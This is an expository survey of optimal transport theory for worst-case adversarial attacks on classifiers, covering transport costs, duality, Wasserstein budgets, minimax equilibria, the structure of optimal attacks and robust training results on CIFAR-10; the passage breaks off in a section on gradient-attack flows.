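# Optimal transport descriptions of worst-case adversarial attacks on classifiers

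## The classification game and the transport tools it needs

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier puts it in the wrong class. Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in neural networks, and it has since been found well outside image benchmarks. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) lists stickers that disrupt stop-sign recognition, glasses designed to evade face recognition, voice commands that people cannot hear, and jailbreaks of large language models. The usual defence is adversarial training, which fits the classifier to the worst alteration of each training input. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) reports that stronger attacks had made most other defences ineffective.

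Breaking a defence does not show whether a better one exists. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another at the least cost, can settle this for a given data distribution and a given kind of attacker. If an attacker can turn a picture of class 1 and a picture of class 2 into the same altered picture, no classifier can get both right. Pairing off as much of one class as possible with the other in this way is a transport problem. When the two classes are equally frequent, its solution gives the lowest error that any classifier can reach against this attacker.

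### The players and the payoff

Each input x lies in a space X (for images, the space of all pixel vectors) and carries one of K class labels. The data distribution μ is the joint distribution of inputs and labels. It splits into class measures μ_1, …, μ_K, where μ_i(A) is the probability that an input lies in the set A and belongs to class i. The total mass of μ_i is therefore the frequency of class i, and the K masses add to 1.

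Most of what follows uses one small example. Two equally frequent classes lie on a line. Class 1 occurs at positions 0 and 1, class 2 at positions 1 and 2, and within each class both positions are equally likely. So μ_1 has mass ¼ at each of 0 and 1, and μ_2 has mass ¼ at each of 1 and 2.

The learner picks a classifier f. A soft classifier assigns each input x probabilities f_1(x), …, f_K(x) that add up to 1, and a hard classifier assigns probability 1 to a single class. The loss on an input of class i is 1 − f_i(x), which is the probability of error when the label is drawn at random from f(x). For example, if f(x) = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the true class is 2, the loss is 0.8. For hard classifiers this is the ordinary 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. It extends linearly to soft classifiers, so a fifty-fifty blend of two classifiers has the average of their losses.

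The adversary replaces μ by another distribution ν, with class measures ν_1, …, ν_K. The expected loss after the attack is

R(f, ν) = Σ_i ∫ (1 − f_i(x)) dν_i(x),

and the attack costs the adversary C(μ, ν), the cheapest way of rearranging μ into ν. The payoff of the game is

R(f, ν) − C(μ, ν).

The learner tries to minimize the payoff, while the adversary tries to maximize it. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, set the cost of changing a label to infinity because an altered input normally keeps its true class, and they make clear that this is a modelling choice. C(μ, ν) then becomes a sum of separate costs C(μ_i, ν_i), and every ν_i has exactly the same mass as μ_i. The adversary can therefore move the inputs in a class but cannot make the class rarer.

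The adversarial risk of f is its expected loss under the worst permitted attack. In the most common model, the adversary may move each input by at most a distance ε, the adversarial budget. The matching cost is 0 for moves of at most ε and infinite for longer ones. Every permitted attack then has zero cost, so the cost term vanishes and the worst-case payoff equals the adversarial risk. If the cost instead penalises distance by a finite amount, the cost term remains, and "penalised value" is a safer name for the worst-case payoff.

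The learner has to name the class of the original input, wherever the adversary has moved it. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, contrast this with a definition that compares the prediction with the true label at the new position. A perfect labelling rule has zero risk at every budget under that definition. Under the one used here, even the best possible classifier can have positive risk, and the risk can reach zero only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart.

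### Bayes error, before and after an attack

Without an adversary, ν = μ, and the learner's best reply is to name the class with the most mass at each input. The remaining error is the Bayes error, which for discrete data equals 1 − Σ_x max_i μ_i({x}). In the example, the largest masses at 0, 1 and 2 are ¼ each, so the Bayes error is 1 − ¾ = ¼. All of it comes from position 1, where the classes overlap and the learner can't always classify both correctly.

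With a budget of ½, the adversary can move class 1 from 0 to ½ and from 1 to 1½, and class 2 from 1 to ½ and from 2 to 1½. The two class measures are then identical, so every classifier errs half the time, and the lowest achievable error doubles from ¼ to ½. Pydi (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, describes this optimal adversarial risk as the analogue of the Bayes risk, so a classifier that attains it is a robust Bayes classifier.

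### Couplings and transport cost

For the transport side, drop the class frequencies and look at the two shapes alone: P has mass ½ at 0 and ½ at 1, and Q has mass ½ at 1 and ½ at 2. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution π of pairs (x, x') whose first coordinate has distribution P and whose second has distribution Q. It is a plan for moving P onto Q, since π states how much of the mass at x goes to x'. Given a cost c(x, x') per unit of mass, the transport cost is the smallest total cost over all couplings:

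C(P, Q) = min over couplings π of ∫ c(x, x') dπ(x, x').

Three couplings of P and Q, priced under three costs, come out as follows.

| Coupling | cost \|x − x'\| | cost (x − x')² | cost 1 for any move, 0 for none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift everything: 0 to 1, 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave 1 alone, send 0 to 2 | 1 | 2 | ½ |
| Choose x and x' independently | 1 | 1½ | ¾ |

The smallest number in each column is the transport cost. Squared distance favours many short moves over one long one, whereas a fixed cost per move favours leaving mass where it is. Under plain distance, the choice of plan makes no difference here because all the mass has to move to the right. The adversary's preferences depend on the cost function in the same way, so the choice of c affects which attack the adversary chooses as well as the cost of that attack.

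### Prices that prove a plan optimal

How does one know that no cheaper coupling exists? Kantorovich duality answers this with prices. Imagine a haulage firm that buys mass at x for φ(x) and sells it at x' for ψ(x'). Its customers accept only if its mark-up never exceeds the cost of doing the job themselves:

ψ(x') − φ(x) ≤ c(x, x') for all x and x'.

Functions that satisfy this inequality are called potentials for the cost c. Averaging it over any coupling shows that the firm's profit, ∫ ψ dQ − ∫ φ dP, is at most the cost of that coupling. So every admissible pair of prices gives a lower bound on the transport cost. Kantorovich duality is the stronger result that, under mild conditions on c, the supremum of these bounds equals the transport cost.

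In the example, set φ(x) = x and ψ(x') = x'. The mark-up is x' − x, which is at most |x' − x| and, when positions are whole numbers, also at most (x' − x)². The profit is 1½ − ½ = 1. For each cost function, there is a coupling with total cost 1, so both minima in the table are correct. Much of the theory of adversarial risk consists of similar arguments, which pair an attack with a set of prices and prove that their values agree. In the classification game, the prices encode a classifier.

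### Total variation

Under the flat fee in the table's last column, the transport cost is the total variation distance between P and Q, which is also the largest difference Q(A) − P(A) over all sets A. Duality connects the two descriptions, because setting both prices to 1 on A and 0 elsewhere is admissible and gives a total of Q(A) − P(A). For A = {2}, this is ½ − 0 = ½, as in the table.

Total variation determines the Bayes error when two classes are equally frequent:

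Bayes error = ½ (1 − total variation).

The example gives ½ (1 − ½) = ¼, as before. In transport terms, the mass that stays put is the mass on which the classes coincide, and the learner's error is half of that mass. With an adversary, pairs of points that are close enough to meet also count as coinciding. This one change extends the Bayes formula to the adversarial setting.

### Barycenters

Transport between more than two distributions needs a common target. The classical Wasserstein barycenter of probability measures ϱ_1, …, ϱ_K is the probability measure ϱ that minimises the summed transport cost C(ϱ_1, ϱ) + … + C(ϱ_K, ϱ). For three unit point masses at 0, 1 and 5, the barycenter under squared distance is a point mass at the mean, 2, with cost 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. Under plain distance, it is a point mass at the median, 1, with cost 1 + 0 + 4 = 5.

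For measures that are spread out, one can couple all K of them at once and define the cost of each tuple of points as the cost of moving them to their best common location. Applied to P and Q with squared distance, this pairs 0 with 1 and 1 with 2 and moves each pair to its midpoint. The barycenter has mass ½ at each of the points ½ and 1½, which are where the adversary with budget ½ moved the classes. An adversary wants to make different classes indistinguishable, so it looks for common locations with low transport cost. García Trillos and colleagues generalise the classical barycenter problem, which requires equal masses and makes all of the mass meet, because classes differ in frequency and some inputs are best left alone. The textbook *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) covers both duality and classical barycenters.

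### Who moves first

In practice the learner moves first. It releases a classifier, and the adversary designs an attack against that classifier. The relevant number is then

inf over f of sup over ν of { R(f, ν) − C(μ, ν) }.

If the order is reversed, to sup over ν of inf over f, the adversary commits to an attacked distribution and the learner replies with the best classifier for it. This problem is much easier to analyse because the learner's reply is the Bayes classifier for ν. Its value is never higher than that of the original problem, since the learner now sees the adversary's move before choosing. A minimax theorem states conditions under which the two values are equal. John von Neumann proved the first such theorem in 1928.

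An adversary may be able to make every pair of classes overlap without being able to make all of them overlap at once. Take three equally frequent classes, each concentrated at one corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and an adversary that can move each point by up to 1.1. Any two classes can meet around the midpoint of the side between them, but all three can't meet because even the centre of the triangle is about 1.155 from each corner.

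Suppose the learner must use a hard classifier and moves first. The classifier gives each midpoint only one label, so at least one of the two classes that can reach it can be misclassified there. This is true for every pair, so at least two of the three classes can be misclassified, and the best adversarial risk is ⅔. If the adversary moves first instead, its best plan is to send half of each class to each of the two midpoints that class can reach. Every midpoint then holds mass ⅙ from each of two classes. The learner can classify only one of them correctly, so the error is ½, which is ⅙ lower than when the learner moves first.

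Soft classifiers remove this gap by blending classes, which is well behaved because the loss is linear. The learner assigns probability ½ to each of two classes wherever both can reach, and probability 1 to the nearby class elsewhere. No class has a loss above ½, whatever the adversary does, so both orders of play now give ½.

A saddle point is a pair of moves (f̂, ν̂) from which neither player gains by deviating alone, so ν̂ is a worst-case attack on f̂ and f̂ is a best classifier for ν̂. In the two-class example on the line with budget ½, let f̂ output (½, ½) everywhere and let ν̂ be the attack that makes the classes coincide. This pair is a saddle point because the value stays at ½ if either player changes move alone. When a saddle point exists, the two orders of play have the same value.

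For two classes, Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that hard classifiers suffice. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, with the adversary limited to distance ε, the values agree and an exact equilibrium exists. In more general metric spaces, they prove that the values agree but not that an optimal decision region exists, only that moves can come arbitrarily close to optimal. For any number of classes, García Trillos and colleagues show that the values agree for soft classifiers, under technical conditions on the cost, and they build a saddle point from the solution of a transport problem and its dual. The last step needs extra care for the hard-budget cost, because the resulting function must be measurable, meaning regular enough for its expected loss to be defined.

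### Two meanings of "agnostic"

The triangle shows that the value depends on which classifiers the learner may use. The transport results mostly concern an unrestricted learner, who may choose any measurable soft classifier. García Trillos and colleagues call such a learner agnostic because it isn't committed to a particular model, such as a linear one or a given network architecture, and its classifier need not be smooth.

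In learning theory, "agnostic" usually means something else. An agnostic PAC ("probably approximately correct") learner is given a fixed class of classifiers H, say all linear ones, and a finite sample. With high probability, it must return a classifier whose error is close to that of the best member of H. It is agnostic about the data because the definition doesn't assume that any member of H has zero error. Kim and Kwon connect the two usages when they write that people in statistical learning call the unrestricted setting "agnostic learning, which refers to model-freeness". That is a loose description of agnostic PAC learning, where the model class is fixed and the target error depends on it.

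Suppose the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier on some distribution is 0.10, and the best linear classifier has a risk of 0.18. A PAC learner for linear classifiers that reaches 0.19 succeeds if the permitted margin is 0.01. Its risk is still 0.09 above the unrestricted optimum, and more data cannot bring a linear classifier below 0.18. It is therefore clearer to use "unrestricted learner" for the transport setting and keep "agnostic" for PAC learning.

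A one-line inequality connects them. If F is the set of all measurable soft classifiers and H is any part of it, then

inf over f in F of sup over ν of { R(f, ν) − C(μ, ν) } ≤ inf over f in H of sup over ν of { R(f, ν) − C(μ, ν) },

because a search through a larger set cannot end at a higher minimum. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, stress that this holds for neural networks, kernel machines or any other family, and that the left-hand side can be the easier of the two to compute. The same reasoning works for any loss function, provided that both sides use the same one.

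The inequality gives only a lower bound. A trained network's error may be far above it because of the architecture, the training procedure or a shortage of data, and the bound can't be used to tell which. With three or more classes, the bound can also be out of reach for hard classifiers, which must output a single label. In the triangle example, the unrestricted optimum is ½, but no hard classifier gets below ⅔.

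### From two classes to limit theorems

The first exact results date from 2019 and cover two equally frequent classes. Bhagoji and colleagues expressed the lowest achievable 0-1 loss in terms of a transport cost between the classes, and compared this minimum with the losses of robustly trained networks on standard image datasets. In December 2019, Pydi and Jog published a similar formula with a shorter proof, based on Strassen's theorem on couplings that keep most of the mass within a given distance. They also derived optimal classifiers for several families of distributions on the real line.

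Real classes rarely have equal frequencies. At NeurIPS 2021, Pydi and Jog extended Strassen's theorem and the resulting formula for the lowest error to measures of different total mass. They noted that their proofs did not extend to more than two classes. García Trillos and colleagues settled that case in 2022 using the generalised barycenter problem and multimarginal transport, which couples more than two measures at once.

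These exact formulas all use the 0-1 loss, but most classifiers are trained with other losses, above all cross-entropy. García Trillos and García Trillos closed much of this gap in October 2025 with dual and barycenter formulations for general convex losses. In September 2026, Kim and Kwon proved central limit theorems for the multiclass problem. These theorems describe how the optimal adversarial risk computed from a random sample fluctuates around its expected value and, after smoothing, around the population value.

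## What the adversary's cost allows against a fixed classifier

All of these results take the adversary's cost c as given. Its effect is easiest to see once the learner has released a classifier f and only the adversary still has a move to make. The adversary then solves the inner half of the game,

sup over ν of { R(f, ν) − C(μ, ν) },

and the answer depends heavily on how c prices distance and changes of label.

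### A limit on every move or on the average move

The hard-budget cost caps each move separately. An attack has finite cost only if some coupling of μ and ν moves no input further than ε. The smallest cap for which such a coupling exists is the ∞-Wasserstein distance W_∞(μ, ν). García Trillos and colleagues therefore rewrite the hard-budget game so that the adversary can choose any ν with W_∞(μ, ν) ≤ ε at zero cost.

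Power costs, c(x, x') = d(x, x')^p/τ, charge for distance instead. Here d is the distance on the input space, p ≥ 1 controls how steeply the charge rises with distance, and a larger τ makes all movement cheaper. The matching distance between distributions is

W_p(μ, ν) = (min over couplings π of ∫ d(x, x')^p dπ)^(1/p).

The constraint W_p(μ, ν) ≤ ε limits only the average of d^p, so the adversary can leave some inputs unchanged and move others much further than ε. With τ = ε^p, the cost d^p/τ becomes (d/ε)^p. As p grows, this tends to 0 for moves shorter than ε and to infinity for longer ones, so the hard budget, which forbids moves longer than ε, is the limiting case of the power costs.

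Relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence), long the most popular way of comparing distributions in robust optimisation, would not work here because it is infinite whenever ν puts mass where μ has none. An adversary with a finite entropy budget can make some pictures more frequent but can't alter the pictures themselves, so it causes no errors if f classifies all the data correctly. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, give this restriction as their motive for using transport costs.

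*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) compares grey-scale histograms of three images: one recorded by a camera that loses contrast, the true image, and one too dark to show much detail. The relative entropy between the recorded image and the true one is 5.05, but only 2.33 for the dark one, so any entropy ball around the recorded image that contains the true image also contains the dark one. W_1 gives the sensible order, with the true image closer (30.7) than the dark one (84.0).

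### Ten points near a decision boundary

Suppose a hard classifier f correctly classifies ten equally weighted data points that lie 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 from its decision boundary. A point that reaches the boundary counts as an error. The adversary has a limit of 0.1.

If the limit applies to W_∞, only the nearest point can reach the boundary, and the error is 10%.

If the budget applies to W_1, the ten points may move an average of 0.1 each, or 1.0 in total. The adversary causes the most errors by moving the points nearest the decision boundary first. Moving the four nearest points by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 uses the whole total, so the error is 40%. The fourth point moves four times as far as the hard budget allows.

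A W_2 limit of 0.1 means that the squared distances may average at most 0.01, or total 0.1 over the ten points. Moving the two nearest points uses 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Moving the third would take 0.09, but only 0.05 is left, so the adversary moves 5/9 of its mass. In practice, this is a randomised attack that alters the third input with probability 5/9. The error is (2 + 5/9)/10, or about 25.6%.

The same arithmetic gives the error at other limits:

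| Limit | W_∞ | W_2 | W_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 25.6% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 44% | 58.3% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Limit at which all ten points flip | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The order within each row follows from W_1 ≤ W_2 ≤ W_∞, which holds for any two distributions. At the same limit, the W_1 adversary can use every attack available to the W_2 adversary, which can use every attack available to the W_∞ adversary. A robust error rate "at ε = 0.1" therefore means little unless the distance is specified. Under the constant transport cost that gives total variation, a limit of 0.1 also lets the adversary flip 10% of the points, but it can choose any of them, including the one furthest from the boundary.

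### The price of a label

The example kept the labels fixed because changing a label has infinite cost. An infinite cost is a general way to fix one part of a distribution, and *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) uses it for problems in which some marginal must not shift. In classification, the fixed part is the distribution of labels. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2025), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, call the resulting distance label-preserving. An attack can't even out the class frequencies, so some mass of a more frequent class must stay unmatched.

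If changing a label adds a finite cost κ to any cost for distance, the adversary can cause an error on a correctly classified input either by moving it across the boundary or by leaving it in place and changing its label. The cost of an error is the smaller of the two. In the ten-point example with a W_1 limit of 0.1 and κ = 0.25, the adversary moves the points at 0.1 and 0.2 and uses the remaining 0.7 of its budget to relabel 2.8 of the others, which raises the error from 40% to 48%.

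Relabelling moves mass from one class to another, so the class masses μ_i no longer constrain the attack. If κ = 0, the adversary can make every prediction of a fixed hard classifier wrong, however far apart the classes are. In the penalised game with the 0-1 loss, relabelling gains the adversary nothing once κ ≥ 1, because it can raise the loss by at most 1. Any such κ therefore gives the same value as an infinite label cost. A smaller κ would suit a problem in which annotators make mistakes, but it is a poor model of someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign, because the sticker doesn't change the correct label.

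### From a search over distributions to a search at each point

The adversary's problem is a search over all distributions ν, which looks hopeless even for a small data set. It reduces to a separate search at each data point. To see why, write the payoff class by class, with ℓ(f(x'), i) for the loss:

Σ_i ∫ ℓ(f(x'), i) dν_i(x') − Σ_i min over π_i of ∫ c(x, x') dπ_i(x, x').

Here π_i runs over the couplings of μ_i and ν_i. Subtracting a minimum is the same as adding the maximum of the negative. Since ν_i is the second marginal of π_i, the first term is also an integral against π_i. The two terms combine into

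sup over π_1, …, π_K of Σ_i ∫ [ℓ(f(x'), i) − c(x, x')] dπ_i(x, x').

The attacked distribution no longer appears as a separate unknown. The only remaining requirement is that the first marginal of π_i equals μ_i, so the adversary can decide for each x separately where its mass goes. An average over several destinations is never better than the best destination. Hence, provided that the best value at x is a measurable function of x,

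sup over ν of { R(f, ν) − C(μ, ν) } = Σ_i ∫ sup over x' of { ℓ(f(x'), i) − c(x, x') } dμ_i(x).

The function inside the last integral is a c-transform of the loss, which is the largest value, over all moves from x, of the loss minus the cost of the move. Under the hard-budget cost, it is the largest loss within distance ε of x, and the right-hand side is the usual objective of adversarial training. An adversary who alters inputs one at a time can therefore raise the expected loss as much as one who reshapes the whole distribution.

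For a hard classifier and the 0-1 loss, the c-transform at a correctly classified point is 1 minus the minimum cost of moving it into another class's region, or 0 if that cost exceeds 1. The penalised adversary attacks whenever this cost is less than 1, the increase in loss from an error. With c = d^p/τ, it attacks exactly the correctly classified points within distance τ^(1/p) of the decision boundary.

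A matching theorem for budgets comes from Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation, the study of decisions that hold up against every distribution near the observed one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn published a version for finite samples and piecewise concave losses in 2018. That year, Sinha and colleagues applied the penalised form to adversarial training. Blanchet and Murthy's theorem, published in a journal in 2019, covers any baseline distribution on a complete separable metric space. Gao and Kleywegt proved a very similar result at nearly the same time for costs that are powers of a distance.

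The 2016 version of Blanchet and Murthy's theorem assumes a finite cost that is zero only when x = x'. This excludes both the hard-budget cost and the infinite label cost. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) drops these conditions. It allows any measurable cost with values in [0, ∞] that is zero when x = x', and shows that duality then holds exactly when one can exchange the supremum and the integral as above.

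### How a multiplier turns a budget into a penalty

Let L(ρ) be the largest expected loss that the adversary can cause with attacks of transport cost at most ρ. For a W_p limit of ε, take c = d^p and ρ = ε^p. Choose any number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, as a price per unit of transport cost. For every permitted attack, ρ − C(μ, ν) is at least 0, so

R(f, ν) ≤ R(f, ν) + λ(ρ − C(μ, ν)) ≤ λρ + Σ_i ∫ sup over x' of { ℓ(f(x'), i) − λc(x, x') } dμ_i(x).

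Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on L(ρ). By the duality theorem, the smallest of these bounds equals L(ρ) for every ρ > 0, so L(ρ) can be found by searching over the single number λ, with a separate maximisation at each data point, instead of searching over all distributions.

Zhang and colleagues prove this from the graph of L. The adversary can blend two attacks, and the blend has the average of their losses and at most the average of their costs, so L is concave. A concave function is the lower envelope of its tangent lines. The tangent with slope λ meets the vertical axis at the penalised value for the cost λc, so the penalised values for all λ determine L. Going from the graph to its tangents is a Legendre transform, and a second transform recovers the graph. The multiplier λ is the slope of L, which is the extra loss per unit of budget when the budget increases slightly.

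In the ten-point example with a W_2 limit of 0.1, ρ is 0.01 and the best multiplier λ is 1/0.09, about 11.1. With this multiplier, the nearest point contributes 1 − 0.01/0.09 ≈ 0.889 to the penalised value, the second contributes 0.556, and the rest contribute nothing. The average over the ten points is 0.144, and adding λρ = 0.111 gives 0.256. This equals the error of the attack above, which proves that no attack within the limit does better. The penalised value is smaller than the worst-case error because it subtracts λ times the attack's transport cost.

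In principle, then, each budget has a matching penalty. García Trillos and colleagues use a formal argument to match the power cost d^p/τ to some W_p ball, but they add that the relation between τ and ε is not explicit. The example shows one obstacle, which is that a single τ can match many values of ε. Set τ = 0.09, so that 1/τ equals the multiplier just found. Flipping the third point now costs exactly as much as it gains, so the optimal attacks flip anywhere from two to three points, and their W_2 sizes range from 0.071 to 0.118. A single budget can also match many penalties. Under the W_1 limit of 0.1, every multiplier from 2 to 2.5 is optimal.

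The match also depends on the classifier. If a different f doubles all ten distances, the adversary with τ = 0.09 flips only the nearest point, and the W_2 size of the attack is 0.063. So if τ stays fixed during training while f improves, the adversary's W_2 budget keeps changing.

The hard budget has no such link, because multiplying a cost of 0 or infinity by a positive λ doesn't change it. In the example, the worst-case error is a step function of ε, so it isn't concave and the tangent argument fails. Zhang and colleagues treat W_∞ separately.

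The dual formula can also fail at zero budget. In one example, all the data sit at 0 and the loss is 1 everywhere except at 0, where it is 0. The worst-case loss is therefore 0 with no budget but 1 with any positive budget, because moving the data any distance from 0 is enough. In classification, this would correspond to data lying exactly on the boundary.

A modeller may also want several budgets, such as one for distance and one for relabelling. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) states a duality theorem for several transport costs at once, each of which has its own limit and may be infinite. In the ten-point example, an adversary who may move points by 0.1 on average and relabel 5% of the mass can raise the classifier's error to 45%.

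### The shape of a worst-case attack

Blanchet and Murthy give two conditions that identify an optimal attack: it moves mass from x only to points x' that maximise ℓ(f(x'), i) − λ\*c(x, x'), where λ\* is the optimal multiplier, and it uses the whole budget unless λ\* = 0. If λ\* = 0, the budget is large enough to move every input to a point of maximal loss.

For the 0-1 loss this becomes a threshold rule. The adversary moves every point whose cost of reaching an error is below 1/λ\*, leaves the points above the threshold alone, and moves just enough of the mass at the threshold to use up the budget. In the W_2 example, moving the points below the threshold brings the average cost over the data set to 0.005, and moving all of the third point as well would raise it to 0.014. With a budget of 0.010, the adversary can therefore move (0.010 − 0.005)/(0.014 − 0.005) = 5/9 of the third point's mass,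 as before. If no mass sits exactly at the threshold, the worst-case error is the share of the data within a neighbourhood of the error region.

Against a fixed classifier, an average budget behaves like a hard budget whose radius depends on the data. Under the W_1 limit of 0.1, the adversary flips the same four points as under a hard budget of 0.4.

Gao and Kleywegt show that, with N data points, whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one on at most N + 1 points in which at most one data point's mass is split between two destinations. Once the candidate destinations are known, choosing what share of each point to send where is a linear program with one budget constraint, which has an optimal solution that splits at most one point.

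A worst case need not exist if the loss is unbounded. Gao and Kleywegt put all the data at 0, allow a W_1 distance of θ, and set the loss at x to max(x − a, 0) for some a > 0. The adversary can move a small share s of the mass to θ/s, for an expected loss of θ − sa. This approaches θ as s shrinks but never reaches it, so no attack is optimal. If the loss grows faster than the transport cost, the worst-case loss is infinite for any positive budget. The 0-1 loss can't cause either problem because it is bounded.

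Many practical attacks send each input to a single new place. Bertolace and colleagues prove that attacks restricted in this way give only a lower bound on the worst case over a W_1 ball. The same is true under W_2 in the ten-point example, where an adversary who can't split mass flips two points, or 20%, while one who can split it reaches 25.6%. Treating each data point as several lighter copies shrinks the gap. With two copies of each point the restricted adversary reaches 25%, and with nine it reaches the full 25.6%.

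Bertolace and colleagues describe a second defect of such attacks. Cross-entropy keeps growing as a misclassified input moves deeper into the wrong region, so an attack that maximises it under an average budget can waste much of that budget on inputs that are already misclassified. They add an entropy term to the transport plan to discourage this. In tests on synthetic data and MNIST images of handwritten digits, their method produced stronger attacks than a standard one-step method at comparable budgets, especially small ones.

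### Why optimal attacks do not cross

When c is squared distance, an optimal attack must also match points to destinations within each class so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. For example, if an attack sends two points of the same class from 0 to 3 and from 1 to 2, the squared distances add up to 9 + 1 = 10. Swapping the destinations lowers the total to 4 + 4 = 8 and produces exactly the same attacked data, so the original attack can't have been optimal.

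A map is cyclically monotone if, for any finite set of points, reshuffling their destinations never lowers the total squared distance between points and destinations. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, prove that the optimal adversarial map always has this property. Brenier's theorem describes the map that carries one given distribution onto another with the least total squared distance, when the first has a density. The adversarial result needs no density, so it applies to a finite training set.

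The proof measures unnecessary movement by the Monge gap of a map T, which is the average squared distance over which T moves the data, minus the squared W_2 distance between the data before and after the move. In the two-point example the gap is 5 − 4 = 1. Replacing T with an optimal coupling between the same two distributions leaves the expected loss unchanged and lowers the transport penalty by λ times the Monge gap. The adversary's objective rises by that amount but still can't exceed the optimum, so T falls short of the optimum by at least λ times its Monge gap, and a map with a positive gap is never optimal.

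A map with no Monge gap can still be a useless attack. For example, the map that leaves every input in place has no gap and does no damage. Cyclical monotonicity therefore narrows the search for attacks but doesn't measure how effective they are. It also rules out little under a hard budget, because if two inputs can swap destinations without either moving farther than ε, the swap adds no transport cost. Labels stay fixed during a swap, and the same altered image may cause a different loss under a different label, so only swaps within a class are sure to preserve the total loss.

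### Neural transport maps

The pointwise formula requires the global maximum of ℓ(f(x'), i) − λ‖x' − x‖² at each data point x. Sinha and colleagues found that this is easy to compute when the gradient of the loss is M-Lipschitz (it changes at a rate of at most M) and λ > M/2. The penalty's curvature then outweighs that of the loss, so the objective has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find.

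This condition is of little use for neural networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that even a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute, and that loose upper bounds reach about a million for standard architectures such as AlexNet. If λ is large enough to guarantee the condition, the attacked inputs stay so close to the originals that the adversary is harmless. At realistic values of λ, the problem has many local maxima, and gradient ascent from each data point may end at a poor one.

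On a line, such ascent still gives a cyclically monotone map if the steps are small enough, but in the plane it may not. The paper constructs a loss with two bumps, one at (6, 2) and a higher one at (−6, −2), and starts the ascent from (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The first point ends near (2.2, 2.0) and the second near (−4.0, −2.0). Swapping the two destinations would lower the transport cost, so the map is not cyclically monotone.

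The paper proposes two repairs:

- Multi-start particle ascent works on a batch of training inputs. After a round of gradient ascent, it pools all the destinations found so far, and each input takes the one that is best for it after paying for the distance. Several inputs may share a destination. The rounds alternate until a final reassignment, which makes the map cyclically monotone on the batch. If the data have a positive density everywhere, the attack approaches the global optimum as the batch grows, for every λ > 0.
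- The other method trains a single neural network as the map. By a theorem of Rockafellar, the cyclically monotone maps are exactly those that pick a subgradient (a generalised slope) of a convex function at each point. The authors therefore use an input-convex neural network, whose weights and activations guarantee that its output is convex in its input, and take its gradient as the attack. Training alternates between improving this map and improving the classifier.

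They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them with attacks of Euclidean length at most 0.5. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard iterative attack, and AutoAttack is a suite of attacks designed to catch models that only appear robust because their gradients are uninformative. The results include these:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | Monge gap | Time (s) |
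|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.12% | 14.76% | 0.20% | – | – |
| Hard-budget adversarial training | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 8.06 × 10⁻⁴ | 659 |
| Particle ascent | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 8.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,320 |
| Unconstrained neural map | 89.46% | 50.34% | 44.27% | 3.25 × 10⁻³ | 11,051 |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 4.71 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,612 |
| Convex-network map | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | 4,037 |

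The convex-network map does 7.45 percentage points better than hard-budget training under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack is itself a hard-budget attack. It beats the unconstrained map by more than 13 points, and this comparison is more informative because both methods train a network as the adversary.

The two most robust models have the two smallest Monge gaps, but the pattern doesn't hold at larger gaps. A method based on sampling from a flow, which isn't in the table, has the largest gap at 5.63 × 10⁻³, yet it reaches 50.37% under AutoAttack and beats plain particle ascent. This fits the theory, which implies only that a large gap hurts.

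The paper describes the convex-network method as faster than every other distributionally robust baseline, but in its own table plain particle ascent takes a third of the time. On CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, newly collected test sets without any attack, both new methods beat the other robust models but not ordinary training. On CIFAR-10.1, ordinary training scores 87.12% and the convex-network map scores 82.56%.

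The same ideas also worked on a control task, in which a policy balances a pole on a cart while the adversary varies the pole's mass and length. The convex-network method kept the pole up longest in every test condition, including those with poles heavier or shorter than any in training.

### Attacks as flows

Most attacks used in practice rely on gradients and are not formulated in terms of transport. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces x by x + ε·sign(∇ℓ), where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The iterated version takes many smaller steps and, after each step, projects the result back into the permitted ball around the original input.

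Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, study what happens as the step size goes to 0. They show that, along a subsequence of step sizes, the iterated attack converges to a continuous path u(t). Write E for the negative of the loss. Leaving aside the constraint that keeps the path inside the ball, it satisfies

|u'(t)| ≤ 1 and dE(u(t))/dt ≤ −|∇E(u(t))|.

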